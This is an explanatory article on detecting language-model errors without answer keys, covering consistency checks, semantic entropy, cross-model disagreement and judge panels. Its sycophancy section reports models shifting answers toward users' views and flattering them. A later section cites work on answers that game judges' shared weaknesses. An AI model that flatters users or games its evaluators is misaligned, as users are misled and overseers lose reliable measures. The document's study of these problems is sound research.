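# Detecting AI Model Errors Without Labelled Answers: Consistency Checks and Self-Critique

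## What it means to detect errors without labels

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text, and some of what it writes is wrong. The usual way to measure how much is wrong is to ask the model questions with known answers and compare its replies with those answers. Each known answer is called a label, or ground truth. Label-free error detection tries to find a model's mistakes without labels, using only the model's behaviour, such as whether it gives the same reply twice, whether its replies are consistent with each other, and whether it changes its answer when a user objects. Researchers turn this behaviour into a number, called a label-free signal, and treat an answer as a likely error if its number is suspiciously high or low.

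A check that uses no labels either flags an answer or passes it. When it flags one, someone at least knows where to look. A pass is much harder to interpret, because a mistake that leaves no trace in the model's behaviour looks the same as a correct answer.

### Why there is no answer key

A forecast can't be labelled right or wrong until its outcome is known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built 3,000 tests around forecasts of events that resolve in 2028, so nobody can mark the forecasts until then. Past events are an imperfect substitute because their outcomes may already be in the model's training data, and some kinds of question have no suitable past events to draw on, as was the case for pandemics before 2020.

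Other labels cost too much. Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* that specialised uses of a model need specialised judges, and that there may be too many such uses to pay for them all. Labels can also come late. A deployed model receives inputs unlike its training data, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) set out in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* to estimate the resulting drop in accuracy before anyone had labelled the new data.

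For questions of judgement, the correct answer may be impossible to find out or agree on. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give the example of bail in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If a court jails a suspect, nobody will ever see whether that person would have offended again if released, and people may disagree about what the right decision was. Their main concern is a model that is better than the people checking it. When a chess program outplays every human, people can still see who won a game, but they cannot say for certain which of the program's moves were mistakes.

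Missing labels are a bigger problem for some questions than for others. A forecast for 2028 will eventually turn out right or wrong, and a chess position has a true value even if nobody knows it, so "error" has a clear meaning in both cases. Advice on how to deal with a difficult colleague may have no single correct answer, in which case it is unclear what an error detector would detect.

### Five signals

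The simplest check is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. The answers can differ because a model normally picks its words partly at random. Self-consistency is the share of answers that match the most common one. A refinement called semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing and measures their spread across the groups.

Logical checks compare a model's answers to several related questions. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Fluri and colleagues explain that if it does not, at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, though the check does not show which.

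Pushback means objecting to an answer and watching whether it changes. The objection may state an opinion or only ask "Are you sure?". Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that different model components handle these two cases, which is a reason to treat them as separate tests.

In self-critique, the tester asks the model whether its answer is wrong and, if so, where. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could repair an error once somebody showed them where it was, but could not reliably find the error themselves.

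Lastly, a tester can use a second model, either to answer the same question or to read the first model's answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026) use a second model as a reader in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. In one of their examples, a model states that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A second model reads the answer and assigns a low probability to "1942", which signals a possible error.

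### Flagging, estimating and ranking

People use these signals for three jobs, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another. The most demanding job is to flag individual answers, so that a user or reviewer knows which ones to distrust. The other two are to estimate an overall error rate, such as "about one answer in ten is wrong", and to rank several models from best to worst.

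Chen, Liu and colleagues define flagging wrong answers and estimating accuracy separately. An estimate is good if it is close to the true accuracy, while a set of flags is good if it includes few right answers and misses few wrong ones. Counting good flags gives a good estimate, but a good estimate doesn't guarantee good flags. If a method flagged 100 answers out of 1,000 as wrong, when a completely different 100 were wrong, its estimate of the error rate would be exactly right, but its flags would be useless to anyone reading a particular answer.

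Estimates also tend to be rough. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) describes a method that predicts a model's accuracy on a new task from the model's confidence scores. The method beat the alternatives in 8 of 12 settings and did as well as labelling 40 test examples per task, though no method was reliable in every setting. An estimate from 40 random labelled examples is itself rough, with a standard error of about six percentage points if the true accuracy is 80%.

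Ranking models requires even less information. Dhurandhar and colleagues take three models at a time and have each one judge the other two, for instance by how closely their answers match its own. In their illustration, the models get 80%, 60% and 40% of five questions right. Both of the better models agree least with the weakest one, so the method ranks it last without an answer key. The method depends on models making different mistakes. For models with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, the paper's theorem guarantees that the method identifies the weakest model only if every pair gives the same wrong answer on fewer than 10% of the questions. Otherwise, the method may still work, but it isn't guaranteed to.

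Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters whose probabilities were more logically consistent also tended to have better Brier scores (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome), with correlations above 0.9 for some logical rules. This supports using consistency to choose between forecasters, but a consistent forecast from the chosen one may still be wrong.

### Sycophancy

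All three jobs rest on the assumption that an answer is right or wrong in itself. Sycophancy does not fit it well. Sycophancy means shifting an answer toward what the user believes or wants, beyond what the user's evidence warrants. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), an influential early paper, described it as matching the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Under that description, an answer key would reveal it.

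Later definitions of error rely less on an answer key. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer is correct. Suppose a model is about to answer A, but switches to B after the user says, without giving a reason, that the answer is probably B. If the answer key also has B, the model gets full marks. Yet it might have switched to C just as readily had the user suggested C, so the user learns nothing from its agreement. Detecting this fault requires comparing the model's answers under different suggestions. *Pander Score* (2026) makes such a comparison without labels by holding the claim fixed and measuring how far the model's expressed support for it rises and falls with the support implied by the user's wording.

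The phrase "beyond what the evidence warrants" makes the definition hard to apply, because a user's good argument should change the model's answer, and somebody has to decide which arguments are good. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) calls the meaning of "sycophancy" contested and notes a growing distinction between giving way on substance and merely being flattering or warm. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats warmth alone as harmless. It counts a reply as sycophantic when affirming the user displaces independent judgement or a correction the user needed, even if the reply contains no factual error.

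Answer keys help least with personal advice. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a user who asks whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, told the user they were not at fault and praised their intention to clean up. Human commenters had pointed out that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. Across eight models, 90% of replies to open-ended questions accepted the user's framing, compared with 60% of human replies. Because the human replies are not necessarily correct, the gap suggests that the models accept users' framing too often but doesn't prove that any one reply was a mistake.

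User satisfaction can't replace labelled answers either. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports research in which users rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic AI again.

### Precision, recall and AUROC

When answers are clearly right or wrong, there are standard ways to measure how well a detector flags the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A detector flags 60 of the wrong answers and 45 of the 900 right ones.

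| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Right answers | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors, here 60 out of 105, or 57%. Recall is the share of errors that receive a flag, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of correct answers that receive a flag, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Of the 895 answers without a flag, 40 are wrong, or about 4.5%, so a reader who uses only unflagged answers runs a bit less than half the 10% risk of error in picking from all the answers at random.

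Most detectors give each answer a score, and these figures change with the threshold the user sets for flagging. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on that threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the detector in the example can only flag or not flag, it flags only the wrong answer in 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The two answers tie in another 41%, and ties count half, so the AUROC is about 0.78.

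AUROC can mislead because it ignores how common errors are. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show that precision can fall sharply when what a detector looks for becomes rare, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same detector would catch about 6 of them among some 50 false alarms, a precision of 11%. If 500 were wrong, precision would rise to 92%, but 200 of the 675 unflagged answers would be errors. The AUROC would be the same in both cases. How far an unflagged answer can be trusted therefore depends on the error rate, which is usually unknown without labels.

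### Silent failures

The 40 wrong answers that passed are silent failures, meaning wrong or overly agreeable answers that a check does not flag. They are unlikely to be a random sample of the model's errors, because each signal misses particular kinds of errors.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) illustrates this with pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also accept the true statement, a contradiction that anyone can spot without knowing arithmetic. In the other 4, they reject the true statement, so their answers are as consistent as correct ones would be.

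One check can also miss an error that another detects. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited a small Apple model that runs on users' devices. A classifier using features a user could see, such as length, hedging and stated confidence, could barely tell the model's confident errors from its confident correct answers (AUROC 0.55). Comparing five sampled answers per question worked better, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on arithmetic problems.

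Researchers need labels to count silent failures. Most studies use questions with known answers, hide those answers from the detector, and then use them to score it. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the detector receives a question and the model's answer and returns an error score. A separate language model compares the answer with the reference answer to decide whether it was wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, and had people check the automatic marking.

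The results carry over only as far as the test questions resemble those the detector will be used on. Trivia sets with answer keys include only questions people can settle, which excludes forecasts for 2028. Detectors trained on labelled examples are especially vulnerable to a mismatch. One that Farquhar and colleagues tested for comparison got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Much personal advice has no label to check against. To score moral verdicts, Cheng and colleagues used the top comment on a Reddit forum as a substitute for a correct answer, and by that standard the models cleared users in 42% of the cases where the user was at fault.

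## What unlabelled answers can and cannot prove

A tester who doesn't know the right answers may still know how they must relate to each other. Two opposite claims cannot both be true, and the world record for the 100 metres cannot get slower over time. Fluri and colleagues turn this into a general test. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be questions for a model f. Let P be a relation between the questions and Q a relation between the answers, both simple enough for a person to check. The test needs a P and a Q such that whenever P holds for the questions, Q must hold for the true answers. The model is consistent if its own answers obey the same rule:

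P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For example, P might be "the second question asks whether the first event will fail to happen" and Q "the two probabilities add up to 100%". If a model gives 60% to an event and 55% to its opposite, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because Q would hold if both were right. This is true regardless of how the model works or how often it errs. As with the World Cup forecasts, the check does not show which answer to fix.

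One violation is enough to show that a model is inconsistent. Showing that it is consistent on every possible input is much harder, and for some rules computationally intractable. Even perfect consistency would not make the answers right. A forecaster that gives 50% to everything always passes the negation test, and so does one that swaps every probability with that of the opposite event. (For probabilities, a theorem of Bruno de Finetti characterises which sets of numbers can fit together at all.)

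Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules without exceptions, so that every violation is a real error. They accept that these rules find fewer errors than looser ones would. Even with a strict rule, a violation proves an error only if a true answer exists; otherwise, it shows only that the model's answers conflict.

### When two models are wrong together

A second model may help find errors that the first makes consistently. If both answer the same questions, they will disagree wherever only one of them is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues work out how much this method depends on the models making different mistakes. They consider only false claims. The first model wrongly accepts a share p₁ of them, and the second a share p₂. False agreement, or FA, is the share that both accept.

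To find FA, let E₁ be 1 when the first model accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second model. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so the average of the product is FA. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA − p₁p₂. Their correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives

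FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap that arises because the models tend to fail on the same claims. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same 4%. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.28 for one way of reading verdicts from models' internal activations. At that correlation, the second term adds 0.28 × 0.16, or 4.5 percentage points, which raises the overlap to 8.5%. The second model then objects to 58% of the first model's false acceptances, instead of 80%.

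The formula also shows that choosing a very different second model can increase false agreement. Suppose a tester replaces the second model with one that accepts 35% of false claims but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.10 with the first model's. False agreement rises slightly, to 8.9%, because the new model's extra mistakes outweigh its greater independence.

If the tester knows the error rates but not the correlation, false agreement can still lie only within certain limits, called the Fréchet bounds:

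max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two error rates, and it cannot be zero if the error rates add up to more than 100%. For example, if two models accept 70% and 60% of false claims, both must accept at least 30% of them. Error rates this high can occur in models that accept almost any claim. For more accurate models, the lower bound is zero and the range is wide. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent errors would give a false agreement of 0.5%, but the upper bound is 5%, ten times as much. Even computing these bounds requires labels, because p₁ and p₂ are error rates.

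### The consistency floor

Gorbett and colleagues get a lower bound without labels by applying the P-implies-Q idea to both models at once. They use complement pairs, in which exactly one of two claims is true, and ask each model about each claim separately. A model that accepts the false claim either accepts the true one too, which is a contradiction, or rejects it, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip.

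Every false agreement therefore falls into one of four groups: both models contradict themselves, both flip, or one contradicts itself while the other flips, which can happen in two ways. The rates of these four groups add up to FA. Measuring three of these rates requires knowing which claim is false. The fourth, the rate at which both models contradict themselves, can be measured without knowing this, because a model that accepts both claims has accepted the false one, whichever it is. This rate is called the consistency floor (CF). Each pair contains exactly one false claim, so a share of pairs is also a share of false claims, and CF ≤ FA.

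In the earlier example with 61 and 72, the 10 shared errors in 100 pairs were 6 contradictions and 4 flips, so FA is 10% and CF is 6%. To see what a tester without labels could conclude, suppose that in 80 of the other 90 pairs both models accept only the true statement, and that in the last 10 they accept no statement in common.

| Verdicts | Pairs | Actual shared errors | Shared errors the verdicts allow |
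|---|---|---|---|
| Both models accept both statements | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both models accept the same single statement | 84 | 4 | 0 to 84 |
| No statement that both models accept | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 6 to 90 |

From the verdicts alone, false agreement could be anywhere from 6% to 90%. The upper limit, U, is the share of pairs in which both models accept at least one common statement. Gorbett and colleagues prove that U and the lower limit, CF, are sharp, meaning that no method can narrow the range using only the verdicts. The proof treats each pair separately. When both models accept the same single statement, the pair contains an error if that statement is false but not if it is true, and the verdicts are compatible with either. Assuming the fewest possible errors in every pair gives CF, and assuming the most gives U.

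By the same argument, the rate of shared flips cannot be identified, because different rates would produce exactly the same data. When both models accept "61 is less than 72" and reject the reverse, their agreement is correct, but the same verdicts would be a shared flip if the reverse were true. Collecting more verdicts of this kind doesn't help identify the rate.

The unlabelled answers alone can't rule out the imagined world. Someone who can do arithmetic would immediately reject it, but only by using a label, the correct answer. Even someone who can't would doubt that two decent models had flipped 84 pairs out of 100, but that doubt assumes the models are decent.

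The floor can also be zero when false agreement is high. A model trained to treat opposite claims consistently will rarely contradict itself, and nearly all its remaining errors will be flips. The floor then falls whether or not the model has become more accurate.

Badly made pairs are a separate problem. A program that generates complement pairs by swapping countries might pair "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in the United States", but both can be true because there is also a Paris in Texas. Two models that accept both statements would add to the floor without making a mistake.

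### Estimating error rates from agreement

An older line of work draws much stronger conclusions from unlabelled answers by making assumptions about how errors arise. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) considers the case where the people who compile patient records make mistakes and the patients' true responses are unavailable. Its method estimates the true responses and the error rates together.

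It starts from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out for language models:

1. For each item, compute the probability of every possible true answer. This is proportional to how common that answer is, multiplied by the probability that each model would respond as it did if that answer were true.
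2. Using these probabilities as weights, count again how common each answer is and how often each model gives each response to it.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. A model that often agrees with the likely answer gets a low error rate, so its vote counts for more in the next round.

The multiplication in the first step is valid only if the models' errors are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true answer is known, learning that one model got it wrong doesn't change the probability that another did. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model, and describes it as a simplification of reality that has proved very useful. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation* (2021), when Dawid and Skene published the method, nobody knew whether the data were enough to determine the error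 rates. Later work proved that they can be if the independence assumption holds. One approach uses how often each combination of answers occurs among three annotators.

A simpler estimator shows why three are enough. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the fact that two models answering yes-or-no questions agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and they are both wrong on a share e₁₂ of questions, their agreement rate is

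a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

The error rates here cover all questions, not only false claims. If errors are independent, e₁₂ equals e₁e₂, and the equation becomes 2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). Three models form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown error rates. The solution for the first model is

1 − 2e₁ = √[(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)]

Suppose three models are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, each pair agrees on 68% of questions, and the formula correctly gives an error rate of 20%. The formula also assumes that every model does better than chance, because three models that were each wrong 80% of the time would agree just as often.

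Shared errors make the estimates too low because the formula counts all agreement beyond the expected coincidences as a sign of accuracy. If each pair of models has an error correlation of 0.28, agreement rises to 77% and the formula gives an error rate of 13.3% instead of 20%. If the three models make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree, and the estimated error rate is zero.

Without the independence assumption, there are too few equations to determine the error rates. N models have 2ᴺ − 1 unknowns: the error rate of each model and the joint error rate of every group of two or more. We can measure only one agreement rate for each group, which gives N fewer equations than unknowns. Three models give four equations for seven unknowns, and adding models only increases the shortfall. Platanios and colleagues therefore choose, from the infinitely many solutions, the one in which errors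 are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow.

For classifiers that sorted noun phrases into categories such as "river" and "fruit", the improved method's estimates of the error rates were off by 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for the formula that assumes full independence. An error of 2.8 points is large here because many of the true error rates were below 10%. The formula also produced some impossible values. On a harder task, identifying from brain scans which of two story passages a person had been reading, the improved method was off by 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 points with eight.

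Choosing the least dependent solution works if errors are only mildly dependent. It does not help with three copies of the same model, because they agree on everything and the solution closest to independence is that none of them ever errs. The noun-phrase classifiers were far more varied, since each used a different kind of evidence, such as spelling or nearby verbs, but their joint error rates still differed from what independence predicts by about eight times the predicted value on average. A follow-up by Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, adds logical rules. Answers that break a rule count as evidence of error, while agreement still counts as evidence of accuracy.

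*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) accepts the general agreement equations but calls their use for independent classifiers flawed, partly because an agreement rate reduces all the possible patterns of votes to a single number. This matters if a model's errors fall mainly on one kind of question. Suppose half of all claims are false, and each of three models accepts 40% of the false claims but never rejects a true one. Suppose also that their errors are independent once the truth is known. Each model is wrong 20% of the time, but any two are both wrong 8% of the time instead of 4%, because all their errors fall on the false claims. The formula for independent classifiers then gives an error rate of 13.9% instead of 20%. The Dawid–Skene model can handle this case because it gives each model separate error rates for true and false claims.

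It cannot handle errors that remain dependent once the true answer is known. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges, two of which share training data and prompts. The true answer is equally likely to be yes or no.

| | Votes yes if the truth is no | Votes yes if the truth is yes | Vote on this item |
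|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 91.5% | 28.0% | No |
| Judge 2 | 2.8% | 38.3% | Yes |
| Judge 3 | 98.0% | 25.5% | Yes |

Under the independence assumption, multiplying the probabilities of the three votes gives a 96.8% probability that the truth is yes. The real probability is 3.8%. Judges 2 and 3 almost never both vote yes, and when they do, the truth is far more likely to be no. A calculation that treats the judges separately cannot account for this, even though each judge's error rate is correct.

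The numbers are contrived, and judges 1 and 3 are worse than chance. But Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the problem can persist even when every judge is better than chance and the number of judges grows without limit. In their construction, there is a fixed chance that most judges swing to the wrong answer together, which the independence rule treats as overwhelming evidence. A rule that accounted for how the judges depend on each other could use the strength of the swing to find the right answer. Their own method has to assume a particular mathematical form for that dependence to learn it without labels.

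Language models share errors often enough to matter here. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues estimated a ceiling on false agreement between two models by taking the lower of their error rates, as estimated by the Dawid–Skene method. On film reviews, actual false agreement exceeded this ceiling for 51 of 78 pairs of models. On short factual statements, it did so for only 9 of 105 pairs, but a tester without labels could not have known which of the two situations applied.

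### Errors common to every judge

Many systems use a panel of models to score answers instead of marking them right or wrong. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that the scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Setting aside each judge's constant tendency to score high or low, they write a score as the answer's true quality plus that judge's error. If the quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same. For example, if three judges each give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and have some feature that leads all three judges to score it 3 points too high.

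This sets a limit on what both averaging and disagreement can do. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of each other. For J judges, Afrin and Shihab show that

- the variance of the average score's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their average, is Var(u)·(J − 1)/J

If Var(c) is 1 and Var(u) is 4, a panel of 4 judges has an error variance of 2 and a disagreement of 3. With 100 judges, the error variance falls to 1.04, almost all of it from shared error, while disagreement rises to 3.96. Because disagreement does not depend on c, judges who rarely disagree may all be wrong, while a panel that often disagrees may still have a reliable average.

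Shared error does more damage when somebody uses the panel to choose among many answers. The highest-scoring answer may be the best one, or it may be the one that gains most from the judges' common weakness. Afrin and Shihab prove that, under certain assumptions about how errors are distributed, response-specific errors inflate the winner's score on average by at most √(2v·log K), where K is the number of answers and v limits how widely the panel's average error varies. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 multiplies this limit by about 1.7. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of quality if a system searched through many answers to get it.

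Estimating shared error requires something from outside the panel, such as a separate measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab call this an anchor. With a single imperfect anchor, noise in the anchor looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel, because every judge appears to overrate an answer that the anchor underrates. Two anchors solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Afrin and Shihab find this independence most believable when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact checking program and a model from outside the panel.

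The anchors, rather than the judges, must therefore now be independent. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) allows an anchor to share errors with the judges, but assumes that a single common factor accounts for everything the judges share. It calls this assumption empirically fragile, because judges with the same base model, prompt template or preference training may share further errors. If these are confined to families of related models, a panel with at least two families is enough to detect and correct for them. The problem remains unsolved when the whole panel shares them.

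### Violations and passes

Disagreement between models proves a minimum number of errors without any of these assumptions. If two models give different answers to 20 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is wrong each time. They have made at least 20 errors between them, so at least one model has an error rate of 10% or more. If they agree on all 100, they could both be perfect or both be wrong every time.

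*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds alarms on this difference. The method checks every possible answer key and raises an alarm if there is none under which all the models meet a chosen standard. In one example, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot replies, choosing the first reply, the second or a tie. One grader declared 10 ties and the other only 3. The graders' totals for the three choices were enough to show that no answer key would let both be more than 46% correct on all three kinds of item. The alarm does not show which grader is at fault or whether the comparisons had right answers, and agreement on wrong answers alone never triggers it.

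Passing a check can still be good evidence that an answer is right, but its strength depends on how many wrong answers also pass. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and a check never flags a right one. If the check catches 90% of the errors, 820 answers pass and 2.4% of them are wrong. If it catches half, 11% of the passing answers are wrong. If all the errors are consistent and the check can't catch them, every answer passes and 20% are wrong, the same as before the check.

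A tester cannot measure a check's catch rate from unlabelled answers alone. The tester can estimate it on similar questions with known answers, or assume it from a theory of how the model errs, such as that its mistakes are random slips or that two models fail independently. Confidence in a passing answer can be no better founded than that estimate or assumption. The tester needs neither to conclude that answers violating a valid rule contain an error.

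## Repeated sampling scored against hidden answer keys

Studies of repeated sampling use hidden answer keys to measure how many errors the method catches. The tester asks a model each question several times and computes a score from the replies alone. The tester then uses the key to check whether the scores rated the wrong replies as more likely to be wrong.

Repeating a question only helps if the replies can differ. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it gives every possible token a probability and then chooses using a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token, so it normally gives the same answer every time. At temperature 1, it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Temperatures between 0 and 1 favour the probable tokens more strongly than temperature 1 does.

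### Three ways to score repeated answers

The simplest method is a majority vote. The tester asks a question K times and counts how often each final answer occurs. Self-consistency is the share of replies that give the most common answer, so if 35 out of 50 replies agree on it, self-consistency is 0.7. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that researchers introduced the vote to make answers more accurate, and only later began to use the winner's share as a measure of confidence. The vote gives the right answer whenever that answer is the most common one, but the share indicates confidence only if right answers also win with larger shares than wrong ones do.

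Counting works badly when the answers are sentences, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" would count as three different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers. A language model compares each new answer with one member of every existing group. If each of the two answers implies the other in the context of the question, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
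3. Work out the share p of answers in each group, and from these shares the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p.

This is the "discrete" version, which needs only the model's text. The full version weights answers by the probabilities the model assigned to their tokens, and the two performed about equally well.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

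A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum, ln 10 or 2.30 nats, and ten identical answers give 0. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by the maximum so that scores from different numbers of samples are comparable, which here gives 0.35. The score does not depend on which group is right. The group of 7 may be wrong and the single odd answer correct, and ten identical answers score 0 even if they are all wrong.

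*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example where the signal works. A very small model answered a multiple-choice question five times and chose D, A, B, D and C. The entropy of these answers was 1.33 nats, above the system's threshold of 0.93, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B.

Grouping can also cause false alarms. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes replied "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The full date implies the year, but not the other way round, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

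SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is meant for longer passages, where some sentences may be right and others wrong. The model writes a passage, then several more from the same prompt. A program compares each sentence of the first passage with each of the other passages, for example by asking a language model whether the other passage supports the sentence. The sentence's score is the average of these verdicts, from 0 if every passage supports it to 1 if none does. The idea is that an invented date of birth will probably change from one passage to the next, while one the model learned in training will probably recur.

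A second passage may also leave a fact out because it covers something else, such as the person's family instead of their career. To avoid this problem, Farquhar and colleagues split a passage into separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the semantic entropy of those answers and the original claim together. They tested the method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

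### Semantic entropy in 2024

Farquhar and colleagues' main test, published in *Nature*, covered six open models of the time, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The questions came from five datasets, including trivia, biology and simple maths problems. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy without the grouping step reached 0.69, as did a classifier trained on labelled examples. The models answered without the reference passages, because they made too few mistakes to study when given them.

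The method targets only mistakes that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, G12D. The researchers explicitly exclude systematic failures of reasoning and misconceptions learned from bad training data.

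Their AUROC of 0.79 covers all wrong answers, not only arbitrary ones. They take the good result as a sign that arbitrary errors were a main category of mistakes. This is reasonable for the models they tested, but the proportions may be different for another model. If a newer model makes mostly systematic errors, the same method will catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

### Errors that repeat

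Repeated sampling measures how strongly a model tends towards an answer. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability p each time, ten independent samples will all give it with probability p¹⁰. For p = 0.95, the tester sees ten identical wrong answers, and an entropy of zero, about 60% of the time.

Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. With 100 samples, the chance that all of them agree falls to 0.6%, but on average 95 still give the same wrong answer, and the entropy is only about 0.2 nats. The extra samples give a better estimate of p, which is the probability that the model gives that answer, not the probability that the answer is right.

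Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if 15 samples and the model's temperature-0 answer all have the same meaning and are all wrong. For each model, they made two test sets with equal numbers of errors, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only inconsistent errors, where the answers varied between samples. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the AUROC of semantic entropy on science questions was 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. Across four models and two datasets, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

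Some of this drop follows from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. If every self-consistent error scores exactly zero, right answers that also score zero tie with the errors, and all other right answers look more suspicious than the errors. Ties count half towards the AUROC and the other cases count zero, so the AUROC is half the share of right answers that score zero and can't be above 0.5.

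Signals that don't depend on repetition also got worse. On the same questions, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.63 for the model's own token probabilities and from 0.92 to 0.79 for a classifier trained on its internal activations. Adding a second model's activations raised the classifier's AUROC to 0.87. The model's repeated errors therefore resemble its right answers in other ways too, which limits how much a tester can gain by combining several signals from one model.

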